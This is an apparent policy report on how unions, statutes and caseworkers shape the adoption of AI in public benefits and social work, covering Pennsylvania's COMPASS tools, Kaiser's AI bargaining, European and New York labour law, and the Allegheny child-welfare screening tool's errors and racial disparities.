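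The two sides describe the group's power differently. Miller and Conti-Cook call it a worker board that will "oversee" the use of generative AI. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* describes its job as "evaluating AI use cases" with employees' views in mind. Overseeing a tool might include the power to stop it, while evaluating it may involve no more than writing a report. The state's public descriptions mention no power to approve or reject anything.

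The group's members are employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, which runs the state's benefits offices. This gives eligibility workers direct access to the people who manage their work. But another department, the Office of Administration, sets AI policy, and the state's digital team, CODE PA, builds software with outside contractors, so someone still has to take the group's suggestions to them.

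### Whether caseworkers shaped COMPASS

A year after creating the group, Pennsylvania announced that members had discussed how AI could help with their duties as caseworkers, and that the two departments had incorporated this input into a "suite of enhancements" to COMPASS, the state's online benefits portal. *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, the announcement, does not link any suggestion to a specific change.

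The suite consists of five tools: an application tracker, a document checker, a way to get income data from employers, a self-service password reset and a program that looks for errors in SNAP cases. When the state launched them in December 2025, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Launches New Tools to Improve Customer Experience* presented them as a response to the federal tax and spending law of July 2025. It named Deloitte, Amazon Web Services and two other partners, but not the union or the collaboration group.

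Only the state appears to document the link. Nava (2025), one of the contractors, also tied its work to the federal law and did not mention the group. The Inquirer quoted Catanese on the side letter and his members' mixed feelings about AI, but reported nothing about their influence on COMPASS. He said some members hope AI will lighten their workload, but some of the benefits aren't yet clear because its use is limited.

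The state's claim could still be true. The state announced the group a little over three months before the law passed, and the first trials of the tools began in October, so members had time to make suggestions. Eligibility workers would already know that blurry scans and forgotten passwords waste their time. But the state could have learned the same things without a committee. County offices in southwestern Pennsylvania tested some of the tools for about two months, according to the Mon Valley Independent's *Pa. offers new online tools to help those applying for SNAP benefits* (2026), and staff there could have reported faults directly. A dated list of the group's suggestions, with the department's answer to each, would show what the committee added.

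Pennsylvania was under a lot of pressure to move quickly. Its SNAP error rate was 9.2% in 2025, down from 16.6% two years earlier. If the 2026 rate is between 8% and 10%, the state will owe about $380 million, but if it is between 6% and 8%, the state will owe half that, according to the Pennsylvania Business Report's *Pennsylvania SNAP error rate falls, but state still faces up to $380M*. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026) says its teams built, tested and launched the five tools in approximately eight weeks. A monthly committee would have met about twice in that time.

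### What the new tools do

Pennsylvania's tools differ in how much of each task they leave to staff. The table includes two chatbots that the Department of Labor & Industry relaunched in June 2025. They answer questions about unemployment benefits and the taxes that fund them.

| Tool | Automated task | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Document checker | First check of whether an upload is readable and relevant | Read the document and decide eligibility |
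| Application tracker | Telling applicants where their case stands | Process the case |
| Income verification | Collecting wage data from employers, if the client agrees | Use the data to assess the case |
| Password reset | Authorising a new password | Nothing in routine cases |
| SNAP Case Checker | Searching cases for likely errors | Review the flagged case and correct it |
| Unemployment chatbots | Answering routine questions | Answer whatever falls outside the approved replies |

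The document checker, the income verification and the case checker also augment the eligibility decision, which staff still make. The password reset removes a chore and needs no AI. In the earlier pilot, ChatGPT mostly augmented writing and research, and participants reported having to edit its output even when it was most helpful.

In a trial on about 12,000 documents, the checker flagged a quarter of them. The state says this cut the number of illegible or incorrect documents by 80% and saved more than 700 staff hours. That works out to about 14 minutes per flagged document, which is plausible if a bad scan usually leads to a letter or a phone call. The state later reported nearly 400,000 scans, with about 30% flagged. If each of those roughly 120,000 flags also saved 14 minutes, the total would be about 28,000 hours.

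That estimate assumes the warnings were as accurate and useful as they were in the trial. The rise from 25% to 30% could mean that more people sent poor photographs, or that the checker raised more false alarms. An applicant with a cracked phone camera might also give up after the third warning, which would reduce the number of bad documents without helping anyone. Caseworkers on the committee could ask how many flagged documents were usable, and how many people uploaded nothing more after a warning.

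The case checker sends daily reports to supervisors, so they see a caseworker's mistakes before she has had a chance to fix them. These reports can protect a family from a wrong payment and the state from a penalty. But supervisors could also use them to rank caseworkers, which a joint committee would want to rule out or regulate before the reports begin.

The unemployment benefits chatbot now handles about 65% more customers without human help than it did before its relaunch. It chooses from answers that staff have approved and passes other questions to a representative, which limits the harm it can do. The increase doesn't show whether those customers got what they needed. There is no sign that the collaboration group influenced the chatbots, which belong to a different department from the group's managers.

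The side letter may have a gap. The human review clause that the Inquirer quoted covers "generative AI tool outputs", but these chatbots do not write new answers, and the state does not describe the SNAP Case Checker as generative AI. The committee can presumably still discuss such tools.

### Interest-based bargaining at Kaiser

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions took longer to negotiate their agreement and made it more detailed. The Alliance represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other Kaiser employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*.

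The two sides used interest-based bargaining, in which negotiators explain why they want something before they argue over proposals. The facilitators illustrated this with two people who both demand the same orange. If one wants the juice and the other the peel, both can have what they want. At Kaiser, the union side wanted workers involved early and managers wanted to introduce tools quickly, so the two sides had to work out whether one procedure could do both.

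About 300 union leaders and 80 managers met in February 2025 to discuss the coming negotiations. A subgroup of 34, with 17 representatives from each side, then worked on AI from May to August with two facilitators. They heard from experts, listed each side's interests, compared possible arrangements and drafted an agreement. This took more than 150 hours, or about 5,100 person-hours if all 34 attended throughout.

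Kochan and colleagues believe that ordinary bargaining could not have produced the result. They may be right, but they had no comparison group. Kochan was also not a complete outsider, because he had suggested both the subgroup and a framework for involving workers before he became an observer. Kaiser and the Alliance could review a draft of the study, and the researchers did not attend management's private meetings.

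Their account reports that some managers did not want another joint committee because they thought the existing ones achieved little, but they said so only in private. Few of the managers who took part were responsible for choosing technology. The method also did not prevent a dispute over pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again for four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser then ended the national talks and settled with each local union separately. The AI agreement survived as an addendum to the local contracts.

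### How early workers should be involved

The hardest argument was over the word "inception". Union representatives wanted workers involved when Kaiser first defined a problem and considered ways to solve it. Some managers thought workers could realistically be involved only after Kaiser had chosen the tool and was planning its rollout.

Managers worried most about speed. AI was changing quickly, competitors were adopting it, and adopting a tool late could mean worse service for patients and staff. Union representatives already had full schedules and would need time to understand unfamiliar products. Discussions with vendors could involve confidential or financial information. Kaiser's regions made many technology decisions separately, so no single manager knew about every idea or small trial. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to endless grievances,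 because nobody could say exactly when an idea began.

Labour replied that leaving workers out had caused the delays. Its representatives described tools that Kaiser had bought before consulting staff, and others for which it had sought staff advice and then ignored it. Problems emerged during the rollout, when they were expensive to fix. Union members also argued that workers trust a new system more readily if their representatives can vouch for it.

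Whether early consultation speeds up or delays a tool depends on how often it prevents rework. Suppose consultation takes four weeks, and a tool that staff can't use needs a 20-week redesign. If consultation cuts the chance of a redesign from 40% to 10%, it saves six weeks on average, so the tool is ready two weeks sooner. If it cuts the chance only to 30%, it saves two weeks, so the tool is ready two weeks later. Kochan and colleagues report examples of rework but not how often it happened, so their study can't show whether consultation saves time overall.

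The confidentiality argument is strong when committee members compare rival bids, because they see prices and trade secrets. But nurses or eligibility workers can say which part of the job wastes the most time without seeing either, and labour most wanted to be involved at this stage, when the problem is being defined. An agency could let the whole committee help define the problem, then have two worker members sign confidentiality agreements and help assess the bids.

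The manager's worry about grievances is also reasonable, but a contract can tie consultation to events that both sides can date. It could require consultation before the agency invites bids or lets any new tool handle real client data. The client data requirement would cover free trials, which a vendor can start without a formal purchase.

### What Kaiser and the Alliance agreed

In *AI and Technology* (2025), Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions promised to use employees' input during the technology's "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. The final text does not contain the word "inception", and a worker whom Kaiser consulted only about training would struggle to prove a breach.

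A national task force of five labour and five management members will discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. Kaiser and the Alliance must set it up within 120 days of ratifying the contract. The task force can hear about planned rollouts, bring in experts and recommend changes to how Kaiser develops or introduces a tool, but it can't require those changes. Its discussions do not replace local notice and bargaining, so unions keep those rights if they take part.

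Ideas from the front line are supposed to come through Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams. In each team, workers and managers from the same department, often with a doctor or dentist, meet regularly to improve their service. The agreement gives the teams training in innovation and calls for improving the database that tracks their projects so that it can also record ideas nobody has yet taken up.

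How the teams' ideas will reach the task force remains unclear. If every team submitted one a year, ten people would receive about 67 ideas a week. The negotiators considered having regional labour–management councils sort them, but the councils were already busy and worked differently from place to place. They left the problem to the task force. They also rejected giving AI to an existing task force on affordability, because its agenda was full. Kochan and colleagues also worried that, under that option, treating AI mainly as a way to save money would favour tools that replace workers.

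The unions got less than they wanted on some matters. They repeatedly asked for a list of the AI that Kaiser already used, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The two sides also argued over the right to "override" an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians already have legal responsibility for their decisions, but the unions also represented people without licences. The final wording calls for human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Many eligibility workers also have no professional licence to cite when they disagree with an AI recommendation.

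Kaiser must tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, "per local practice", and disputes about this go through the local contract. During drafting, the negotiators moved hiring, performance evaluation and discipline to a list of topics the task force may discuss. Job security needed little attention because an earlier agreement protected workers against layoffs caused by new technology. Workers without that protection might be much less willing to suggest tasks for AI.

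### What a county agency could copy

Pennsylvania is closer to most readers' idea of casework, while Kaiser's agreement gives a clearer picture of how a committee should work.

| | Pennsylvania and Local 668 | Kaiser and the Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Group created after the ChatGPT pilot and before the COMPASS tools | Input may start with defining the problem, but need not |
| Power | State describes evaluation and a greater voice | Task force recommends and management decides |
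| Membership | Union-represented employees and Human Services managers | Five from each side, including senior leaders, plus ideas from unit-based teams |
| Enforcement | Binding side letter with no end date | Addendum to local contracts, with much of the wording too loose to enforce |

Kaiser is a health-care employer with a 29-year labour–management partnership. Kochan and colleagues studied the negotiation, not its later results. Kaiser's local unions ratified their contracts around March 2026, which put the deadline for creating the task force at about July, when the study came out. The study is therefore evidence that two large organisations agreed on a procedure, but not that the procedure improved a tool. Earlier research on health records at Kaiser is more informative about results, though it concerns a different technology.

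A county office can't spend 5,100 hours on talks or set up thousands of teams, and it doesn't need to. In an office with 60 eligibility workers, one committee could hear from every team directly, so the office wouldn't need the middle layer that Kaiser lacked. If five workers each spent four hours a month on committee business, the office would have to cover 240 hours a year, about an eighth of a full-time job. It should account for those hours when it sets caseloads, or the representatives' clients will wait longer.

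The management members should include whoever signs technology contracts, since Kaiser's unions spent much of their time talking to people who did not sign them. The committee also needs a way to reach the software's owner. In California, counties share a benefits system called CalSAWS, and the union SEIU 521 describes a joint CalSAWS Innovation Committee in which its members and county managers work on making eligibility workloads more manageable. A single county could recommend a new screen, but it would have to persuade the organisation that runs the shared system.

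Small unions will probably need outside technical help. In Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, labour leaders in Pennsylvania, Ireland and Italy describe relying on allied unions, federations or academics for technical support. A county could pay for a few days of an independent expert's time each year and let both sides ask questions. Both sides would then at least have the same answers, even if managers distrust the union's adviser and workers distrust the vendor's.

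Neither committee reserves a seat for clients or patients, which matters because workers and managers can agree on a tool that suits them both but makes more work for someone else. Pennsylvania's document checker saves caseworkers from deciphering bad scans by asking applicants to retake the photograph. Many applicants will be glad to learn of the problem immediately rather than three weeks later, but someone who applies from a library computer may have to come back another day. If she abandons the upload, a committee that never hears from her could count it as time saved.

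## Legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for consent

A union contract or joint committee depends on an employer agreeing to it or on a union strong enough to insist. Statutes can give workers rights without either condition. The weakest of these rights requires an employer to tell staff about a new tool. A stronger one requires the employer to consult them before deciding, and the strongest requires it to get their consent.

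A social work office might want a transcription tool for home visits that records the conversation, drafts an assessment and logs how long each social worker takes to approve the draft. Staff may care most about the draft, because a wrong sentence could hurt a family, but in most countries the log would give them more legal power than the draft would.

### Information: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by purpose. One entry relevant to casework covers AI that evaluates or monitors workers. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains another, which covers AI that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant or refuse them.

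Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell the affected staff and their representatives that they will be "subject to the use" of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer doesn't have to ask what they think, show them error rates or wait for a reply.

It is unclear whether this duty covers a tool that assesses clients. An eligibility tool is high-risk and a benefits office is a workplace, but the duty concerns workers who are "subject to" the system. A later paragraph of the same article uses that phrase for people about whom a system helps make decisions. On that reading, the applicant is subject to the eligibility tool and the caseworker only uses it. *Recital 92*, in the act's preamble, supports a broader reading. It describes the aim as informing workers about the "planned deployment of high-risk AI systems at the workplace" and ties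 this to protecting fundamental rights. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. The narrow reading fits the wording better, so caseworkers can't count on notice of a tool that scores only their clients.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for these systems. For systems already in use by that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A benefits office that introduces an eligibility tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for two years and nine months before the duty applies.

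The transcription tool probably isn't high-risk if it only drafts notes for a social worker to correct. The act exempts some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task, as long as they don't profile people. The European Commission also treats software as outside the benefits entry if it suggests support services and pre-fills applications from anonymised data, or only recommends which official should assess an application. The tool would come closer to being high-risk if its draft included a finding on whether the client qualified for home care. If the office meant to use the approval log to evaluate staff, the entry on monitoring workers would apply, and the office would clearly have to tell staff.

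Two other duties may help staff more than the notice. From December 2027, too, people who oversee a high-risk system must have the competence, training, authority and support to do so. A caseworker with 200 AI recommendations to approve in a day could argue that her office had made her responsible for oversight without giving her the required support, and she or her union could complain to the national regulator. The duty to promote AI literacy already applies to AI systems at any risk level, so the social workers could cite it now to ask for training on the transcription tool. But the Omnibus weakened this duty by requiring employers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, rather than measures to ensure a sufficient level of it.

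Some national laws go further and are already in force. Spanish employers must give workers' legal representatives information about algorithms, and Portuguese employers must give it to each affected worker individually, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Spanish rule covers the parameters and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs, which is much more useful than learning only that a system exists. A Spanish social worker could use it to ask how the approval log calculates her speed, but she would have a weaker case for asking how the software decides which parts of a visit to leave out.

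### Consultation: France

The AI Act leaves existing consultation duties in place, including those under a 2002 EU directive on informing and consulting employees. That directive covers organisations that carry out an economic activity, so it generally doesn't apply to government offices exercising public powers. Workers in those offices have to rely on national rules for rights to be informed and consulted.

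In France, private employers with at least 50 staff must consult their elected social and economic committee before they introduce new technology or make major changes to working conditions. Many human-service organisations have these committees, including the local funds that pay family and housing benefits, because they are private-law bodies, and the larger non-profit associations that run children's homes. Social workers employed directly by a department, the tier of local government responsible for child protection, have a different committee for public staff, which also gives opinions.

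If the transcription office were a large enough non-profit association, its staff could make several demands through their committee:

1. Before any social worker uses the tool, the employer must explain it in writing, including its likely effects on their work.
2. The committee can appoint an expert to study the tool. The employer normally pays 80% of the fee and the committee pays the rest.
3. The committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none by then, the law treats its opinion as negative.
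4. The employer can then go ahead, even if the opinion is negative.

The committee's main power is that the employer must finish consulting it before introducing a tool. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee. The company argued that it was only running a pilot. The judge held that the company had begun to introduce the tools because employees were already using them, at least in part. The order carried a financial penalty for each breach. Other French courts made similar orders later in 2025.

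These rulings protect the stage when staff can still change the plan. They also mean that the committee may have to give its opinion before anybody has used the tool on a real case, when social workers might not yet know, for example, that it leaves out what a quiet child says. An employer could address this by consulting first on a pilot with a fixed end date and agreed measures, then again before the rollout. That would take longer, but the second opinion would be better informed.

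A suspension is also temporary. A French employer may legally ignore the committee's opinion once it has given the committee everything it asks for and waited two months. Staff gain time, documents and an expert's report, which they can use in bargaining or in public, but they can't make the employer change the template.

British law offers much less on new technology, but it does require consultation on large redundancies. An employer that proposes to dismiss 20 or more people at one establishment within 90 days must start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal, and must discuss ways to avoid the job losses. Worcestershire's plan to cut 22 social care posts could come under this rule, depending on how many of the posts are vacant and where the staff work. The consultation could cover whether the transcription tool saves enough time to make up for the lost posts. If Worcestershire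 brought in the same tool without cutting posts, the rule wouldn't apply.

### Consent: Germany

Employees in private German workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer needs agreement even if it doesn't intend to monitor anyone. The transcription tool would qualify because its log shows how quickly each social worker approves a draft.

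The employer and the council would normally negotiate a written agreement on who can see the log, when the office deletes it, and whether managers can use it in appraisals. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore stop the employer from acting alone, but it can't block the tool indefinitely. If the employer starts without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

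Since 2021 the act has also presumed that a works council needs an expert whenever it has to assess AI, which an employer could previously dispute. The council and the employer still have to agree on who the expert is and what the work will cost. The employer must also inform the council in good time when planning work processes that involve AI, which could be before it chooses a product.

The consent rule covers only AI that lets the employer monitor staff. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, and the employer couldn't see what they typed. In a social work office, the works council therefore has a stronger right over an official transcription tool with access controls and a log than over social workers' use of their own chatbot accounts, even though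 using those accounts could be much worse for a client's privacy.

Public agencies have staff councils instead, under separate laws. Federal law covers the Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefit and counsels jobseekers, and state laws cover city youth welfare offices. Diakonie and Caritas, the Protestant and Catholic welfare organisations that employ much of Germany's social care workforce, follow church rules on staff representation. Most of these rules also require staff representatives to agree to technology that can monitor employees. Because the transcription tool keeps a log, staff in a youth welfare office would have a say over it too.

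The law deliberately gives staff councils less power over the service itself. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of Schleswig-Holstein's staff-council law because they gave staff and conciliation boards too much control. The court held that decisions with a significant effect on an agency's duties to the public must remain with officials who answer to parliament. This is a good reason not to give caseworkers the final decision on eligibility software, but a weaker argument against consulting them, since officials would still decide.

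A council can sometimes get around this limit by bargaining. It might agree to the log quickly if the office promises ten minutes to review each draft and lets social workers change the template. The office might accept because it wants the tool by summer. But when a tool keeps no record of staff activity, the council has little to offer in return for changes, however bad the tool is for clients.

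### New York's ban on transferring work to AI

American states generally don't give workers a right to be consulted about technology outside union bargaining. New York instead restricts what public employers can do with AI. Its LOADinG Act began in 2023 as a bill on accountability in automated government decisions. The Senate sponsor added job protections in June 2024, three days before the bill passed. The legislature has rewritten the act three times since, and the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces the changes.

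| Enacted | Safeguards for the public | Public employers covered by the job protections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Impact assessments and human review | State agencies |
| February 2025 | Both repealed, public list of state AI systems added | State agencies |
| December 2025 | Both restored in some form, for all government agencies | School districts and public universities added |
| February 2026 | Both repealed again, list of state AI systems kept | Counties, cities, towns and villages added |

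The provisions for impact assessments and human review never took effect in either version. The limits on automated decisions in public services, which New York City's DC 37 had supported, are therefore gone, and the act now protects public employees far more than applicants. The February 2026 amendment matters a great deal for casework because counties and New York City run most of the state's benefits and child protection offices.

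The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) bars employers from using AI in ways that lead to the discharge or displacement of staff, or to cuts in their pay, benefits or non-overtime hours. It also bars them from transferring employees' current duties to an AI system. This second ban reaches further than most contract clauses because it covers an office that lets 24 posts lapse and gives their work to software, even if nobody is laid off. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a union leaflet, dates the protection from July 2025 for state employees and from December 2025 for local ones. The protection expires on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews it.

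The bans apply only to an "artificial intelligence system", as defined in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*. The system must be able to control or "meaningfully influence" outcomes that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights, and the definition mentions benefit eligibility and child welfare. The definition excludes basic automation and fixed rules that trigger set actions. So a county could still replace a clerk with a simple program that closes a case when a form is late, even though this might harm a family more than an AI tool that drafts letters.

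The first dispute over the transcription tool would be whether a draft note meaningfully influences a child protection decision. It plausibly does, because a supervisor may rely on it when deciding whether to go to court. The next would be whether writing the first draft is a duty social workers currently perform. If it is, a literal reading of the act bans the tool, because the act makes no exception for tools that staff have agreed to. A union can choose not to complain, but it can't waive the ban in a contract, according to the Manhattan Institute.

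The New York act gives public employees strong protection but no procedure for shaping a tool. A German works council could accept transcription on the condition that managers can't see the log. Social workers in New York would have to negotiate terms like that through their union.

No court or labour board has yet published a ruling on what the act's main terms mean. The Manhattan Institute found no reported disputes under the act, but complaints usually become public only after a decision, often more than a year after filing. In September 2025, CSEA filed a labour complaint against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. The union said automated systems had taken over data entry from its members and reduced their overtime. It relied on bargaining law because the act did not yet cover counties. A similar complaint today would have to rely on the act's ban on transferring duties, because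 the rule on lost hours excludes overtime. The union would also have to show that data-entry software counts as AI under the act's definition.

Another New York bill would require private employers with more than 50 employees to report to the state each year on how AI affects hiring and business practices. The legislature passed it in June 2026, as the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported. In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Researchers might learn from the reports how many jobs non-profit agencies have changed, but the reports would come too late to help a counsellor influence the choice of software.

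### Delay, cost and the next European law

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that New York's act prevents almost any productivity improvement from AI, because most of AI's value comes from moving routine work from people to software. It also expects agencies to avoid AI in casework even where the act might permit it, because managers who don't use it don't risk a complaint. The first argument goes too far, because an AI tool can help a worker with a task without taking it over, and the act's definition leaves out basic automation. The second is stronger, and a family waiting six weeks for food assistance is worse off if the office delays a useful tool because its lawyers are unsure what the act permits.

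The New York State AFL-CIO, a union federation, acknowledges that AI can make services more efficient and calls the job protections common sense. Secure jobs may also make staff more willing to suggest tasks for AI, but this is hard to test under the act, which may prohibit the office from giving those tasks to AI.

Consultation can delay the use of a tool that saves staff time. The 29 practitioners in Kent's transcription pilot reported saving seven hours a week each, or 203 hours a week in total. If a two-month consultation had delayed the pilot by its full length, they would have spent roughly 1,760 extra hours on paperwork. The office can avoid most of that delay by consulting while it compares products and checks data protection, since those steps take weeks anyway. The expert's fee is harder to avoid. A charity with 60 staff might pay more for a technical report than for a year's use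 of the software, so there is a good case for letting several small employers share one expert.

European employers make similar arguments against new EU rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. The European Parliament voted to ask the Commission for a law, and European trade unions want it to be binding, as industriAll Europe reported. The German employers' confederation, BDA, replied in *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026) that numerous EU and national rules already cover such systems and that more bureaucracy would hold back the use of AI. German employers already have to agree monitoring technology with works councils, so a new law might add paperwork for them and few rights for their staff. It could give workers many more rights in countries where their representatives have little say.

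The Commission plans to deal with the subject in a Quality Jobs Act. In its reply to Parliament, it promised a legislative act but left the content open, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. In July 2026 it began a second round of talks with unions and employers (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August, *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reported that the Commission was due to adopt a proposal later in the year but might not propose new measures in every area under discussion. In September the Commission was still inviting public comments (Europalov, *(Under forberedelse) Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Once it adopts a proposal, Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text, and if the act is a directive, each country would need time to put it into national law, so caseworkers are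 unlikely to gain new rights from it before 2028.

### Who gets a say over decisions about clients

Even a strong law on algorithmic management might give caseworkers little influence over the software that assesses their clients, because such a law would cover how employers manage staff. Existing laws have a similar limit. The table applies them to the transcription tool and two others that a human-service organisation might buy.

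| Tool | EU AI Act notice to staff | French consultation | German consent | New York job protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts notes from home visits | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it can record staff activity | Possibly, if drafting counts as an existing duty |
| Scores applications for a benefit | Unclear | Yes, if it changes caseworkers' jobs | Only if it can record staff activity | Yes, if it takes over their work or costs jobs |
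| Ranks caseworkers by speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it leads to job or pay losses |

Staff in Europe have the clearest rights concerning the tool that ranks caseworkers. The tool that scores applications could do the most harm to the public, but a caseworker who thinks it refuses too many disabled applicants would often have to base her objection on how it affects her, such as by logging her decisions or threatening her job. French consultation comes closest to letting her raise the refusals themselves, because the committee can discuss how the tool changes her work. The employer can still ignore what the committee says.

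Under EU data protection law, an organisation must assess the risk in writing before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. A transcription tool records both the social worker and the client, so an office planning to use one has reason to ask both. The law requires this only "where appropriate", so an office can easily skip it, and an office that does ask doesn't have to follow the advice. British law has the same rule, so social workers in England could ask to see the assessment before a pilot and propose that the council consult clients as well.

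The Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School suggests that US states write joint labour–management committees into their procurement rules, so that public employees take part in software purchasing decisions from the start. It also suggests that worker organisations help audit the systems later. Such a purchasing rule could cover the software's accuracy, the reasons shown for a refusal, and the agency's right to change a setting, even if the software neither monitors nor replaces staff. Elected officials would keep the final decision. The rule could also reserve committee seats for clients, who otherwise depend on caseworkers to notice when a tool produces unfair results for them.

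## How caseworkers correct, override or refuse AI in daily work

The law gives caseworkers little say over software that assesses their clients, but once the software is in use they decide every day how far to follow it. A caseworker can edit a draft, overrule a score, change the information she enters, stop using the tool, or approve its output unread. These habits can change whether the tool augments her work or automates it, whatever managers intended when they bought it. Letter writing is automated if she approves every draft unread, even if agency policy requires a human in the loop, and it remains manual if she deletes the drafts and writes her own.

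### What makes a worker check, overrule or give up

Workers edit AI drafts best when they have time and still remember the visit. A social worker who opens Monday's draft on Friday, after five more visits, may catch spelling mistakes but miss errors about what happened.

To overrule a score, a caseworker usually needs to know something that is missing from the tool's data, for example that the violent ex-partner in the records moved abroad last month. It also takes some courage. Child welfare staff in the US design workshops described a fear of blame, which makes agreeing with the score safer for the worker even when it is wrong for the family.

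Changes to the inputs are harder for an agency to see. The recording of a visit contains only speech, so a social worker might improve the record by describing the state of the kitchen aloud in her car. But some risk tools use the histories of everyone listed in a report, so a worker who thinks the score is unfair could leave an uncle off the list. The score would then look normal, and nobody would learn that she disagreed with it.

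*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research finding that people tend to abandon a tool after watching it repeat the same mistake, and are more willing to keep using it if they have some control over the result. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) notes that several attempts to introduce AI tools failed because affected communities or the social workers who had to use them objected.

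### Over-reliance

Automation bias means following software despite having enough information to know it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which a worker misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which she acts on a bad recommendation, perhaps by sending an investigator to a family that did not need one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made over-reliance worse, and having to answer for the decision reduced it. Many of those studies concerned pilots and other operators of technical systems, who, unlike hotline screeners, can often find out what the right answer was.

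Social workers may catch a smaller share of errors in AI drafts as the software improves and errors become rarer. If one draft in a hundred contains a serious error and a social worker approves ten drafts a week, she will come across an error about once every ten weeks. In between, every careful reading will seem like wasted effort.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether child welfare staff notice bad scores. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using the county's records of child welfare, criminal justice and other services. The first version predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report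 the child again if it did not. Staff saw the higher of the two scores.

If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. The label was misleading because staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been using wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history. The county disclosed the error and let researchers study it. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice, and compared them with those staff had seen.

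The tool changed which reports staff investigated, but the share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. Staff still used their own judgment, investigating 66% of the reports that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators in Allegheny don't see the score, so their decisions are a fairly independent sign that the screeners had been right.

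These results are encouraging, but staff still investigated 57% of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled. Some of those families probably needed a visit anyway, and nobody can say how many the county would have left alone without the label. Outside the highest scores, staff showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. An investigator's visit can frighten a family even if nothing comes of it.

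It probably helped that staff could open the original records, where they saw the history that the tool had counted as zero, and that they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. The tool has been in use for ten years, so many of today's screeners have presumably never worked without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve experienced workers' knowledge when introducing an algorithm.

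### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. It uses county data from the two years after the tool's launch, along with observations of staff and interviews with them. The paper reports that following the tool alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, and that staff's judgement reduced this gap to 9 points.

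The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors, such as unreliable identity numbers for children, and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the corrected data, and its figures are the ones to use.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
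|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

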